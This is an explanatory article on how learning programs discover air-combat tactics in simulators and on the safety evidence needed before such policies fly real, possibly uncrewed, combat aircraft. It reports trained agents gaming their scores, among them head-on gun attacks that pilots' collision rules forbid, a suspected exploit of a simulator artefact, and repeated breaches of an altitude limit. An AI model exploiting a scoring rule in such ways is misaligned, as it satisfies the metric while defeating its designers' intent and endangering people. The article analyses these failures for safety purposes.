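# Tactics discovered in simulated air combat, and the safety of autonomous combat aircraft that learn them

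## Simulated air combat and the programs that learn in it

An air combat simulator is a computer program that plays out fights between aircraft. Air forces use simulators to train pilots and plan missions, and engineers use them to compare aircraft designs. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also used them to look for tactics. They set up a simulated fight, decide how to score it, and let a learning program fight it over and over, keeping whatever raises the score. Some of these programs found tactics that no designer had written down. In early experiments with the X-31, a research jet, people studied the results on the ground. Test teams have since put trained programs in control of real fighters, and uncrewed combat aircraft are now firing missiles in tests. This creates a safety problem, because a program that learned to fight in a simulator will meet situations in the air that neither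 its training nor its tests included, and somebody has to judge beforehand what it will do.

### A fight between two aircraft

The simplest form of air combat is a close-range fight between two aircraft. An engagement is one such fight, simulated or flown, that starts from set positions and ends with a kill or at a time limit. US Navy student pilots learn the basics from the Naval Air Training Command (CNATRA) textbook *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering, T-45 Strike* (2016). Their task is to reach a position from which they can use their weapons while denying the enemy the same chance.

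Distance and two angles describe the attacker's position relative to the defender. The angle off tail, measured at the defender, is zero when the attacker is directly behind and 180 degrees when the attacker is directly ahead. The angle off nose, measured at the attacker, is zero when the attacker points straight at the defender. Researchers often call these angles the aspect angle and antenna train angle, as in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). When both angles are near zero, the attacker's gun points at a defender that cannot shoot back. CNATRA defines a "control zone" between 2,000 and 4,000 feet behind a manoeuvring aircraft. An attacker who arrives there with speed and angles under control has an advantage the defender cannot remove.

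An aircraft also has energy, partly from its altitude and partly from its speed, and the pilot can trade one for the other. Engineers often express the total as a height, E = h + v²/2g, where h is altitude, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft at 3,000 metres flying at 200 metres per second has an energy height of about 5,040 metres. If it dives 1,000 metres while thrust and drag cancel out, it speeds up to about 244 metres per second. Hard turns use up energy because the extra lift creates extra drag. A pilot who turns as tightly as possible may get the first shot but then lack the speed or altitude to escape the opponent's.

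Pilots don't fire live ammunition in training, so a rule has to define what counts as a kill. CNATRA counts one second of cumulative tracking with the gunsight on the target, or two valid snap shots as the target crosses the sight. A simulator also needs such a rule, and the choice of rule matters more there because a learning program will adapt to it exactly as written.

### Combat beyond visual range

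Pilots fighting beyond visual range cannot see each other and depend on radar and other sensors. The limit of visual range varies. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) puts it at roughly 12 kilometres on a clear day. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) gives about 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) for a pilot searching the sky with no cue about where to look. A modern fight usually begins beyond visual range and may end within it, according to *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021).

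Stillion compiled more than 1,450 claimed air-to-air victories since 1965 and found that most modern engagements were fought with missiles fired from beyond visual range. In the battle of 7 May 2025 between India and Pakistan, a Pakistani J-10C shot down at least one Indian Rafale with a missile fired from roughly 200 kilometres, according to a Reuters reconstruction summarised by The Aviationist (2025). RNZ (2025) reported that the battle lasted an hour in darkness and that experts estimated it involved about 110 aircraft.

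At such distances, the hard decision is often when to fire. Firing early may give away the aircraft's position, but waiting may let the enemy fire first. Altitude and speed at launch also affect how well the missile performs. The defender tries to break the radar lock or make the missile run out of energy. Close-range dogfights have become less common in war, but Gorton and colleagues found that they were the most frequent learning task in the field, and that only a few studies let the program choose when to use radar or countermeasures.

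### What a simulator computes, and what it leaves out

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open-source air combat simulator. At each step, which covers 0.4 seconds of simulated time, the program being trained chooses a change of heading, altitude and speed, and decides whether to fire. A conventional flight controller turns those choices into movements of the control surfaces and throttle, and a physics model calculates the aircraft's motion in increments of 0.02 seconds or less. Missiles move under thrust, drag and gravity, and grow lighter as their motors burn. The simulator then updates the radar picture, computes the score for the step, checks whether the engagement is over, and sends the program a new description of the scene. A one-against-one fight runs about 104 times faster than real time on a desktop computer. Sun and Tan's training runs for teams of two lasted about 22.5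 million steps, or more than 100 days of simulated flying.

The speed depends on leaving things out. Sun and Tan acknowledge that their radar and missile data are simplified and that their treatment of electronic warfare, communications, terrain, weather and countermeasures is incomplete. Other simulations have left out far more. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which companies' programs fought gun duels in simulated F-16s and the winner beat a human pilot five times out of five. The program had perfect information about both aircraft, and the pilot, in a virtual-reality headset, felt none of the forces of a hard turn, as Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* noted. The simulation represented the gun as a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. There were no missiles, radar or wingmen,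 and fuel was not a concern, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat*. Real sensors give readings that are noisy, late or missing, and a policy trained only on exact readings has had no practice handling these.

A simulator also leaves out fear. Chinese military researchers count freedom from fear among the advantages of an AI pilot, according to FLYING's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. But fear of a collision also keeps pilots apart, and in a simulator only the score can teach a program to keep its distance. In *BVR Gym* (2024), another open simulator, the program's final score is −1 whether the enemy shoots it down, it flies into the ground or time runs out, so losing the aircraft is scored no worse than an inconclusive fight. CNATRA's students, by contrast, must stay at least 500 feet from every other aircraft,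 treat a set altitude at least 10,000 feet up as the ground, and never make a gun attack from within 45 degrees of the target's nose. Those rules came from serious and sometimes tragic mistakes, and a program trained without them has had no reason to follow them.

The simulation gap is the difference between how a learned program behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in the real aircraft. An experiment by Sun and Tan gives some idea of how much a mismatch can matter. They trained a program on a simulated F-16, froze it, and put it in control of four other simulated aircraft. It won 45.5 per cent of its fights when each aircraft had a flight controller tuned to it, and 13.2 per cent when all of them kept the F-16's settings. In the F-22 its win rate fell from 80 per cent to zero. The results show that a program that wins often can stop winning when the flight controller's settings change,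 even if the program itself does not. They come from simulation alone, and only the totals survive, so they do not measure the gap to a real aircraft.

### State, action, policy and score

In a simple example, two identical aircraft fight at close range. Each has a weapon zone that reaches 3.5 kilometres ahead and spans 8 degrees, the dimensions used in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation, in this case distance, angle off tail, angle off nose and altitude. The actions are turn left, turn right, climb, dive and hold course. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. It is often a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers. An aircraft's score is +1 for every step in which the opponent is inside its weapon zone, −1 for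 every step in which it is inside the opponent's, and −100 for hitting the ground.

Suppose the opponent is 2 kilometres away, the angle off tail is 40 degrees and the angle off nose is 30. The aircraft is behind its opponent but not yet pointing at it. An untrained policy acts almost at random. If it happens to turn towards the opponent, the angle off nose falls below 4 degrees a few steps later and the aircraft scores points. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then adjusts the network to make that turn more likely in similar states. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the score at step t and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later points count for less. With γ at 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Evolutionary methods, in which the score is called fitness, have the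 same aim. They use a population of policies, dropping the low scorers and recombining and mutating the rest.

The opponent may follow a fixed script, or, in self-play, it may be a copy or an earlier version of the policy being trained. A self-play opponent improves as the learner does, and no expert has to write it, but training never includes a manoeuvre that no version of the policy tries.

A policy can earn ten points by getting behind the opponent and holding it in the weapon zone for ten steps. It can also fly straight at the opponent, aim slightly sooner than the opponent does, and gain fifteen points while losing five. The score is the same, so a designer who wanted a tail chase may get a head-on duel. Something close to this happened in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), one of the competitors, reported that the winning program beat its opponents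 by facing them and shooting, which fighter pilots do not typically do, and that it had learned this on its own. CNATRA lists its ban on gun attacks from ahead among its rules for avoiding collisions.

### What makes a tactic "discovered"

A tactic counts as discovered here when the designer wrote the score and a search in the simulator produced the behaviour. In an older NASA system, by contrast, engineers improved the rules themselves. Goodrich and McManus, in *Development of a Tactical Guidance Research and Evaluation System (TGRES)*, describe decision logic that predicted where the opponent would go, tried out several combinations of turn, bank and thrust, rated each against hand-written criteria, and flew the best. The flight paths could be intricate, and no one had drawn them in advance, but when the logic performed badly, engineers studied the results and changed the rules. In a learning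 system the training program makes those changes, possibly millions of them, and leaves no explanation of them.

The difference is one of degree, because designers still choose the actions, starting positions and opponents, which all limit what a search can find. Within those limits, the resulting behaviour can still differ greatly from military practice. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020) summarises an earlier warning that generated behaviour may be "non-doctrinal", meaning that a person could fly it but no real force would, or "non-human", for example because it depends on reactions faster than any pilot's. A search may also find tactics that work only in the simulator. The Next Web (2020) reported that, after the AlphaDogfight final, DARPA's programme manager said modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed" and acknowledged that the winner might have been exploiting some digital artefact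 nobody had considered.

### Three routes from discovery to use

People can study a discovered tactic and fly it themselves. Gorton and colleagues mention developing tactics as one use for learning programs, because the programs explore with few restrictions. Only a description of the tactic then passes from the simulator to the aircraft. Analysts have to understand it, and pilots can try it in stages, under the usual training rules, and abandon it when it looks wrong. An undetected simulator error can still kill someone, but the pilot, not the network, decides what to do when the fight no longer matches the description.

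Engineers can instead rewrite the tactic as fixed code. The code must specify an action for every situation that arises, so describing the tactic at its best is no longer enough. In Toubman's account of hand-written behaviour for training simulators, a training specialist says what is needed, an expert on the forces concerned refines it, a programmer turns it into rules, and all three check the result. Readable rules help, but the checks can still miss weaknesses. Goodrich and McManus ran 64 simulated engagements after each change to their logic and 320 once it had settled, always against an opponent that kept to proven tactics. Human pilots then flew against the logic in a domed simulator and exposed "holes" that those runs had missed, because the pilots tried improbable manoeuvres that worked.

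Loading the trained policy itself into an aircraft requires the strongest evidence, because the aircraft then carries all of the policy's learned behaviour, which includes the tactic that people admired and every other response in the network, even those nobody has yet seen. If a state consists of nine numbers and each is divided into only ten bands, there are a billion combinations, and a run of 22.5 million steps can visit at most about 2 per cent of them. Many combinations never occur in flight, and networks often respond sensibly to states that resemble familiar ones. But no one can read the network like a list of rules to find out where its responses stop being sensible.

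Moving to real aircraft adds uncertainty. The AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a sequence from a digital test environment to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and then to uncrewed aircraft for final validation. DARPA's programme head told The War Zone that even in the F-16 flights, a data link supplied the policies with the other aircraft's state. Those flights therefore did not fully test whether a policy could cope with what its own sensors picked up. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts that inputs in live combat will be far more varied than in DARPA's tests. It also argues that collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the uncrewed jets the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters, will require a move from one hand-built F-16 to hundreds of affordable machines.

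This ranking is based on how much untested behaviour reaches the aircraft, not on harm. A pilot who copies a bad tactic may die, whereas an uncrewed jet that makes an error over an empty range may cost only money. A policy trained in millions of practice fights may also outperform a script that someone tested for an afternoon. But the policy has neither a pilot who can drop the tactic nor a set of rules that an engineer can inspect, so other evidence has to make up for the lack of both.

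That evidence is uneven. Simulation experiments supply many engagements, but all of them take place inside a model of the world. Searches for failure look for the cases those experiments missed. Flight tests use real aircraft but can cover few conditions. Mathematical proofs can cover every case that fits their assumptions, and safety monitors can override a policy in flight when it nears a limit. Studies of pilots show what experienced people notice and what they come to trust. Programme records and legal texts show what governments have fielded and what control they require people to keep. For all of this evidence, the question is what it shows about behaviour in situations nobody tested.

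## Experiments with evolved rules

In 1992 a team began using a genetic algorithm to evolve manoeuvres for a simulated X-31, and its main papers appeared between 1995 and 2001. Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000), in *Classifier systems in combat*, describe a program that flew the aircraft using a population of if-then rules, with no neural network. Anyone with the coding table can translate one of those rules into English. The project is a good first case because readers can follow in close detail what the program learned and how.

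The X-31 suited this kind of search because it could fly in ways for which pilots had few established tactics. According to NASA's *X-31 Enhanced Fighter Maneuverability Demonstrator*, its wings stalled when their angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, exceeded 30 degrees, but three paddles behind the engine deflected the exhaust and kept the aircraft controllable far past that point. In November 1992 it reached 70 degrees. A program that started from random rules had none of the habits pilots brought from conventional fighters, and it did not need a person at the controls for every practice fight.

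The team used AASPEM, an existing air combat simulator, to set the X-31 against an F/A-18, a conventional US Navy fighter. The F/A-18 followed a fixed strategy. Each engagement started from one of five geometries and lasted 30 seconds. The program made a decision every tenth of a second, or about 300 per engagement.

### One rule, decoded

Before each decision, the program turned the situation into a string of 20 ones and zeros. Every rule had a condition with 20 positions, each of which held a 1, a 0 or a "don't care" sign (#) that matched either, and an action of 8 bits. One of the rules the team published in 2000 was

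01010010110111010010 / 11010010

The first three positions, 010, are binary for two, which, counting from zero, selects the third of eight 45-degree bands. The rule therefore applies when the X-31's own aspect angle, one of the two angles that describe how the aircraft are placed relative to each other, is between 90 and 135 degrees. (The printed translation of the rule contains an error here, but the coding table is clear.) Another group sets the range at 4,500 to 7,500 feet, and the others specify the remaining conditions, such as speed and altitude. In the action, 110 means a bank of −45 degrees, 100 means an angle of attack of 40 degrees and 10 means a speed of 350 knots. So when the opponent is about a mile away and off to one side, the X-31 should roll, pull its nose up well past the normal stall angle and aim for 350 knots.

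This rule has no #, so it covers exactly one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) situations that the code can express. Putting a # in the third position would widen the band to between 90 and 180 degrees and double the number of situations covered. With three choices at each of 20 positions and 256 possible actions, there are about 890 billion possible rules, too many to test one at a time.

### From a score to new rules

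At each step the program compared the situation with the rules' conditions and applied a matching rule, and AASPEM then calculated how the aircraft moved. At the end of the 30 seconds the program gave the whole engagement one score, based on angular advantage. This is roughly how much better the X-31 was pointing at its opponent than the opponent was pointing at it. The program assigned that score to every rule it had used.

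The genetic algorithm then chose high-scoring rules as parents. It crossed them by cutting two strings at the same place and swapping the ends, and it mutated a few positions at random. If the cut falls after the third bit of the action, the child gets its bank angle from one parent and its angle of attack and speed from the other. Even a one-bit mutation can do a lot of damage. For example, changing the opening 010 to 000 moves the rule from the 90-to-135-degree band to the 0-to-45-degree band, where the same action may be useless.

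Giving the same score to every rule that fired in an engagement is crude, because a rule that wasted two seconds gets as much credit as the rule that won the position. Over many engagements the useless rule tends to score lower, since it also fires in fights that go badly. Researchers call programs of this kind learning classifier systems. John Holland, who also invented the genetic algorithm, introduced them in the 1970s, but his full design was complicated and other researchers struggled to get the behaviour they wanted from it. The X-31 team's fairly primitive version kept succeeding in a much harder setting than the simple problems on which others had failed. The team attributed this to how it assigned credit, how it coded actions and, possibly most important, what it wanted from the search.

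The coding of actions helped because the rules specified results and the simulator worked out how to achieve them. A random rule often specified a combination the aircraft could not reach at that moment, such as a high speed and an extreme angle of attack, and AASPEM then flew the nearest feasible response. Almost any rule therefore produced some flyable motion that the program could score, so the search could start learning to fight without first learning the aircraft's limits. The drawback is that a printed rule does not always describe what the aircraft did. A rule that specifies an angle of 40 degrees may have scored highly when the aircraft reached only 25, and the same rule would produce a different manoeuvre in an aircraft with different limits.

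### What the search found

The best-known results were variants of the Herbst manoeuvre, named after Wolfgang Herbst, a German advocate of fighting beyond the stall. According to NASA's *Flying the Herbst Maneuver*, the pilot uses the whole airframe as a brake, rolls quickly to reverse direction and accelerates away. NASA said the manoeuvre could cut a fighter's turning time by 30 per cent. An X-31 pilot first flew it on 29 April 1993.

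So the tactic was new to the program but already known in aeronautics. This makes the result less novel, but it is better evidence that the method works, since the search found a manoeuvre that specialists already had good reason to believe in. Real flights also support the general idea. NASA reports that when test pilots flew the X-31 in mock combat against comparable aircraft without thrust vectoring, it achieved a potential kill ratio of 30 to 1 through manoeuvres beyond the stall. But those flights did not test the evolved rules, so they can't confirm the details in which the evolved variants differed from the known manoeuvre. The evidence for those details came from the simulator and the opinion of people who knew fighters.

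Smith and colleagues report that test pilots who evaluated the manoeuvres approved of them. This evaluation was much looser than the later formal studies of expert judgement. The pilots also complained that the X-31's opponent never changed its strategy. This was a serious complaint, because a search run against the same opponent thousands of times can tune its timing to that opponent's habits. The score does not show whether a manoeuvre would trouble any F/A-18 pilot or works only because this F/A-18 always turns the same way.

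### When both aircraft learn

The team responded by letting both aircraft learn, in runs of 300 engagements, and tried three schemes. In the simplest, one side learned for a whole run, starting from random rules, while the other kept the rules from its own last turn at learning. Then they swapped roles. The second scheme was the same, except that the team put the rules from the best engagement of a run back into that side's population the next time it learned. In the third, both sides learned all the time. The team returned to the subject in *Two-Sided, Genetics-Based Learning to Discover Novel Fighter Combat Maneuvers* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2001).

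Both aircraft developed what Smith and colleagues call "objectively interesting strategies", but the scores became hard to interpret. The difficulty is known as the red queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Write S(A, B) for the score of rule set A against rule set B. If A₁ and B₁ are the early versions and A₂ and B₂ the later ones, the change in the recorded score is

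S(A₂, B₂) − S(A₁, B₁) = [S(A₂, B₁) − S(A₁, B₁)] + [S(A₂, B₂) − S(A₂, B₁)]

The first bracket is A's improvement against the old opponent, and the second is the change in A's score due to the opponent's own learning. Suppose A scores 10 at first, then learns enough to score 25 against the old opponent, but scores only 10 against the opponent that has also learned. The recorded scores are 10 and 10, the same as if neither side had learned anything. A rising score is also hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the opponent got worse.

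Beating the latest opponent also doesn't guarantee that a rule set would still beat earlier ones. As in rock, paper, scissors, A can learn to beat B, B can change to beat A, and A may then adopt a tactic that the original B would have defeated. Two populations can cycle like this indefinitely. Two-sided learning answered the pilots' complaint about a static opponent, but it also removed a fixed standard for measuring progress. Later projects countered the cycling by keeping a pool of past opponents for the learner to face. In the X-31 work, the simplest check is to save old rule sets and play the new ones against them, which estimates the first bracket directly. The result still depends on which opponents are in the collection.

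### Discovery and control

The team could accept this because its stated goal was to discover novel tactics, and it did not intend the rule population to fly an aircraft. That goal affected nearly every choice in the design. The genetic algorithm kept replacing rules after the population had found something good, so performance often collapsed. A manoeuvre may depend on a dozen rules firing in sequence, and losing one can ruin it. This hardly mattered for the team's purpose, because the good engagement was already on record and someone could study the flight path. The disturbance that destroyed one manoeuvre might also lead to another.

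The result of a project like this is the highest of the scores S₁ to Sₙ from its n engagements. More searching can raise that score but cannot lower it. One brilliant engagement and 299 failures would count as a success, as long as people learned something from the brilliant one. A controller, however, must be judged by how often its particular set of rules will fail in the situations it will face. The best score is very little help in estimating that failure rate, and more searching does not automatically reduce it.

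An obvious first step is to stop the learning and keep the rules from the best engagement. But the best of 300 engagements tends to reflect luck, such as a starting position that happened to suit the manoeuvre, as well as skill, so the frozen rules need to be tested in engagements that weren't used to choose them. If they get through 300 of these without losing control of the aircraft, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the test. No air force would accept a fighter that went out of control once in every hundred fights. Five starting geometries and a single opponent are also a narrow basis for predicting what situations it will meet.

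The score would also have to change, because angular advantage does not account for fuel, the ground or how closely two aircraft pass. The simulator also gave the rules an accurate picture of the fight at every step, which a real aircraft may not have. In January 1995, ice on a real X-31 caused its unheated nose probe to send wrong readings to the flight computers. The aircraft became uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected.

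Researchers still search for new tactics in simulation. Li and Castor, in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, studied simulated two-against-two engagements flown by autonomous agents for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, and tested whether machine learning could predict which side would win.

### SAMUEL and the rough simulator

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory had thought about this step before the X-31 project began. Their system, SAMUEL, learned rules in a simulator for later use elsewhere. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) distinguished the training simulator from the "target environment", which might differ from it. Most work on classifier systems at the time did not make that distinction.

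The test problem was evading a missile in two dimensions. The missile was faster than the aircraft but turned less tightly and lost speed whenever it manoeuvred, so the aircraft could survive by making the missile turn until it ran out of energy. Six coarse sensors reported the aircraft's last turn, the time since detection, and the missile's range, bearing, heading and speed. The program could choose among nine turning rates. It scored 1,000 points if the aircraft escaped or, if the missile hit, 10 points for every second the aircraft had survived.

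That partial credit for lasting longer helps a beginner learn, but it makes the score a less clear measure of escape. A plan that always loses the aircraft at the twentieth second scores 200. A plan that escapes a fifth of the time and otherwise loses the aircraft in the first second averages 208. The scores are nearly the same, although the first plan never saves the aircraft.

SAMUEL's genetic algorithm evolved whole plans, each a complete set of rules, and crossed them by exchanging rules. Each rule in a plan also had a strength, a running prediction of the payoff when that rule fired. *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Schultz and Grefenstette, describes a later version in which a rule's payoff had to be both high and consistent for the rule to be strong. This is a modest step from discovery towards control, since it favours rules that work regularly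 over those that did very well once.

The designers knew their simulators were rough and built the system to learn from them anyway. Their earlier experiments suggested that learned rules would work in the target environment if the training simulator had more noise and more varied conditions than the target. A rule that depends on an exact missile speed cannot do well when the speed keeps changing, so the search drops it. But this method requires the designers to guess in advance how the real world might differ from the simulator. Adding random errors to a missile's speed, for example, does not prepare a plan for a missile that steers in a way the simulator does not include. In 1992 Schultz and Grefenstette were still investigating how well the behaviours would carry over to the real world.

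Researchers have revived the approach with newer methods. Aerospace America reported that in Have Remy, a recent US missile-evasion project with the X-62A, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of different agents and engineers tested them in simplified, randomised scenarios.

### ALPHA against a retired colonel

The most publicised evolved rules appeared in 2016 in ALPHA. Psibernetix, a three-man company in Ohio, created it with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes ALPHA as a simulated enemy for pilots to train against, intended eventually to control uncrewed aircraft. It fought beyond visual range and used more than 150 inputs.

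ALPHA's rules used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A target at some distance might count as 70 per cent "far away" and 30 per cent "medium", and rules for both would then contribute to the decision. The number of rules grows very fast with the number of inputs. Six inputs with three labels each need 3⁶ = 729 rules in a single table. If two tables take three inputs each and each pass one result to a third table, 27 + 27 + 9 = 63 rules are enough. ALPHA consisted of a tree of such small tables, and a genetic method tuned all of them together. Ernest and Cohen acknowledge that splitting up a decision can lose connections between inputs that end up in different tables.

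ALPHA's training used a more careful score than the X-31's. It subtracted points throughout a mission according to how threatened each of ALPHA's aircraft was. If two missions were both won without loss, but the enemy came within moments of a killing shot in one of them, the safer win scored higher. ALPHA trained at first against AFRL's older controller and later against fixed versions of itself.

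Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and an instructor in adversary tactics, could easily beat the older controller. He never scored a kill against the mature version of ALPHA, which shot him down every time. Design Engineering's *Fighter jet AI consistently beats "Top Gun" tactical experts* quoted him as saying that ALPHA seemed aware of his intentions and reacted instantly to his missile launches.

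This result is informative but hard to generalise from. Ernest and Cohen do not say how many engagements were flown, and they leave formal results to later publications. In the mission they analyse, ALPHA had four aircraft against two, partly to make up for its shorter-range missiles and having no supporting radar aircraft. Lee also co-wrote the paper and had worked with the company on ALPHA's tactics, so his defeats are weak evidence of how it would do against a pilot who had not helped shape it. For the same reason, it is difficult to tell which of its tactics the search discovered and which came from him.

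In a broader trial that followed, 12 fighter pilots flew with and against ALPHA. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, ALPHA's simulated aircraft could pull only 1.9 g and were 200 knots slower than the pilots', yet it won numerous fights, including some with equal numbers of aircraft on each side. This makes superior numbers or better aircraft a less likely explanation for its success. The magazine gave no win rate. *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016) describes the simulator as high-fidelity, but Psibernetix's chief executive, Nick Ernest, said "This is not reality" when he presented the results at a trade conference for pilots.

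### What a reviewer can read in a rule

A safety reviewer who has to approve one of these rule sets can pick out every rule that orders a missile launch or an extreme angle of attack, ask an expert whether it makes sense, and delete it if it does not. The reviewer can also notice when a rule lacks a condition. Grefenstette and colleagues give a sample SAMUEL rule that orders a 90-degree turn under certain limits on time, range, speed and the missile's heading, but has no condition on bearing. As written, the aircraft makes the same turn whether the missile is to its left or its right. That may be harmless or a mistake, and the reviewer can ask an expert which it is.

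Knowing when the rule will act is harder. If no rule in SAMUEL matches the situation completely, the program uses those that match the most conditions, so a rule can act when some of its conditions are false. When the best-matching rules specify different turns, the program chooses among them at random, favoring stronger rules. The sample rule covers roughly 580,000 of about 26 million possible sensor readings, and the reviewer also needs the rest of the plan to find out what the aircraft will do in any one of them. In ALPHA, several rules can contribute to a single decision, and in the X-31 system, the simulator could replace an impossible command with a feasible one.

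Tactics also span many decisions. Ernest and Cohen describe one in which an ALPHA aircraft fires a missile that its target can escape only by turning away from the shooter. A second aircraft then fires from the other side, even though its launch computer indicates that the target could easily evade. The shot is good because the first missile has closed off the escape route. Someone who read the second aircraft's firing rule by itself could reasonably mark it as an error. It is just as easy to overlook a real error, since a collision can result from 300 decisions that each look sensible.

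Ernest and Cohen report that they can translate ALPHA's fuzzy rules into formal logic and have a program check whether they satisfy a stated property under all possible initial conditions, which no number of simulated fights can do. The check covers only the properties that people thought to state, and it assumes the inputs are correct. For example, it could establish that the rules never order a launch at an aircraft labelled friendly, but not that the label is correct, which depends on the sensors and the software that interprets them.

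## Experiments with deep reinforcement learning

A reviewer can print ALPHA's rules and question them one at a time. In most later work, a neural network makes the decisions instead, and training gradually adjusts its numerical weights. Networks trained this way can fly a detailed model of an F-16 directly through its stick and throttle, which the X-31 rules never had to do. But these networks have no rules for a reviewer to read, so most of the evidence about them comes from simulated fights.

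### How a network learns to fight

The network takes in the state s and assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a. Training changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, to raise the expected score, J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where E is an average over everything that varies between engagements, including the starting positions, the opponent's moves and the policy's own random choices. A disaster that happens once in a thousand fights therefore hardly changes this average, unless the designer gives it a very large negative score.

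The basic method for raising J is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to change θ to make the action taken at step t more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, is how much better the fight went after that action than fights from the same state usually go. If the aircraft usually collects 4 points from a state, but this time turns left and then collects 7, the advantage is +3 and training makes the left turn more likely. If it collects only 2, the advantage is −2 and the turn becomes less likely. A single result may be luck, so the program averages over thousands of steps before each change to θ.

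The X-31 program gave every rule in an engagement the same credit. In the deep reinforcement learning experiments, a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how well a fight usually turns out from each state, so a bad turn early in a fight can lose credit even if the aircraft went on to win. The critic's estimates come from fights flown by the old policy and soon go out of date, so most methods limit the size of each change to the policy. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a training objective that, for a single successful action, peaks when the action's probability is 1.25 times its old value. An action with a probability of 0.20 would move towards 0.25, and the program would need new fights before raising it further.

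Reinforcement learning doesn't work if the aircraft never scores. To score in a gun duel, the aircraft has to point its nose almost exactly at a nearby opponent, which an untrained network may never do. Designers can add points for partial progress, such as getting behind the opponent, a method called reward shaping. They can also start with easy opponents and make them harder. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour, and that it limits what the search can find because the developer has already specified part of the solution.

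### One policy choosing among others

Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials relied heavily on reward shaping. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes three separate policies, each with its own score. One learned to reach the control zone behind the opponent, using a score that fighter pilots helped design. The other two learned to shoot from any direction. The aggressive shooter earned more for hits at close range, while the conservative one earned the same for hits at most distances and was more careful to avoid being hit from far away.

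Each of these policies moved the controls 50 times a second. A fourth policy, the selector, chose ten times a second which of the three would fly. The team froze the three before training the selector so that they would not change while it learned. Each of the three took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week. Against any given opponent, the selector won at least as often as the best of the three flying alone.

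Layering gives a reviewer a little more to examine. A log of the selector's choices shows, for instance, that the aircraft switched from the control-zone policy to the aggressive shooter just before a pass. The log doesn't show why it switched, and each of the three policies is still a network with more than 12,000 units in its hidden layer.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA began the trials in September 2019 to test whether programs could learn close-range combat before spending more on the idea. It chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and a set of practice opponents, which ranged from a jet that flew straight and level to a network trained by self-play. At the first event, in November 2019, the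 programs struggled just to fly. By January, some of their flying resembled the basic manoeuvres that pilots learn. The programs fought one another in May 2020, and the finals took place online from 18 to 20 August.

An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of its nose. It lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw. The programs could not learn during the events.

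Heron, a company of about 30 people, beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's program against other programs. The program then fought an F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, and won all five fights without Banger getting off a shot. But Banger could learn between fights, and he survived longest in the last one, when he took the fight down towards the altitude limit. This tested an earlier weakness of the program. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that in earlier trials it had broken the limit in almost half of its defensive situations. The team had worked on the problem, and the developer said that "thankfully" the program did not do it again.

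Five wins in a row is a small sample. A program with a 55 per cent chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in twenty. But Lockheed Martin's program, which had a quite different design, also beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues. Together the two results make luck an unlikely explanation, and suggest that much of the advantage came from what the programs had in common, including perfect information and no reluctance to fly close to another aircraft. In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, DARPA's commentator Justin Mock described the achievement as AI that works "in this limited area, in this specific scenario".

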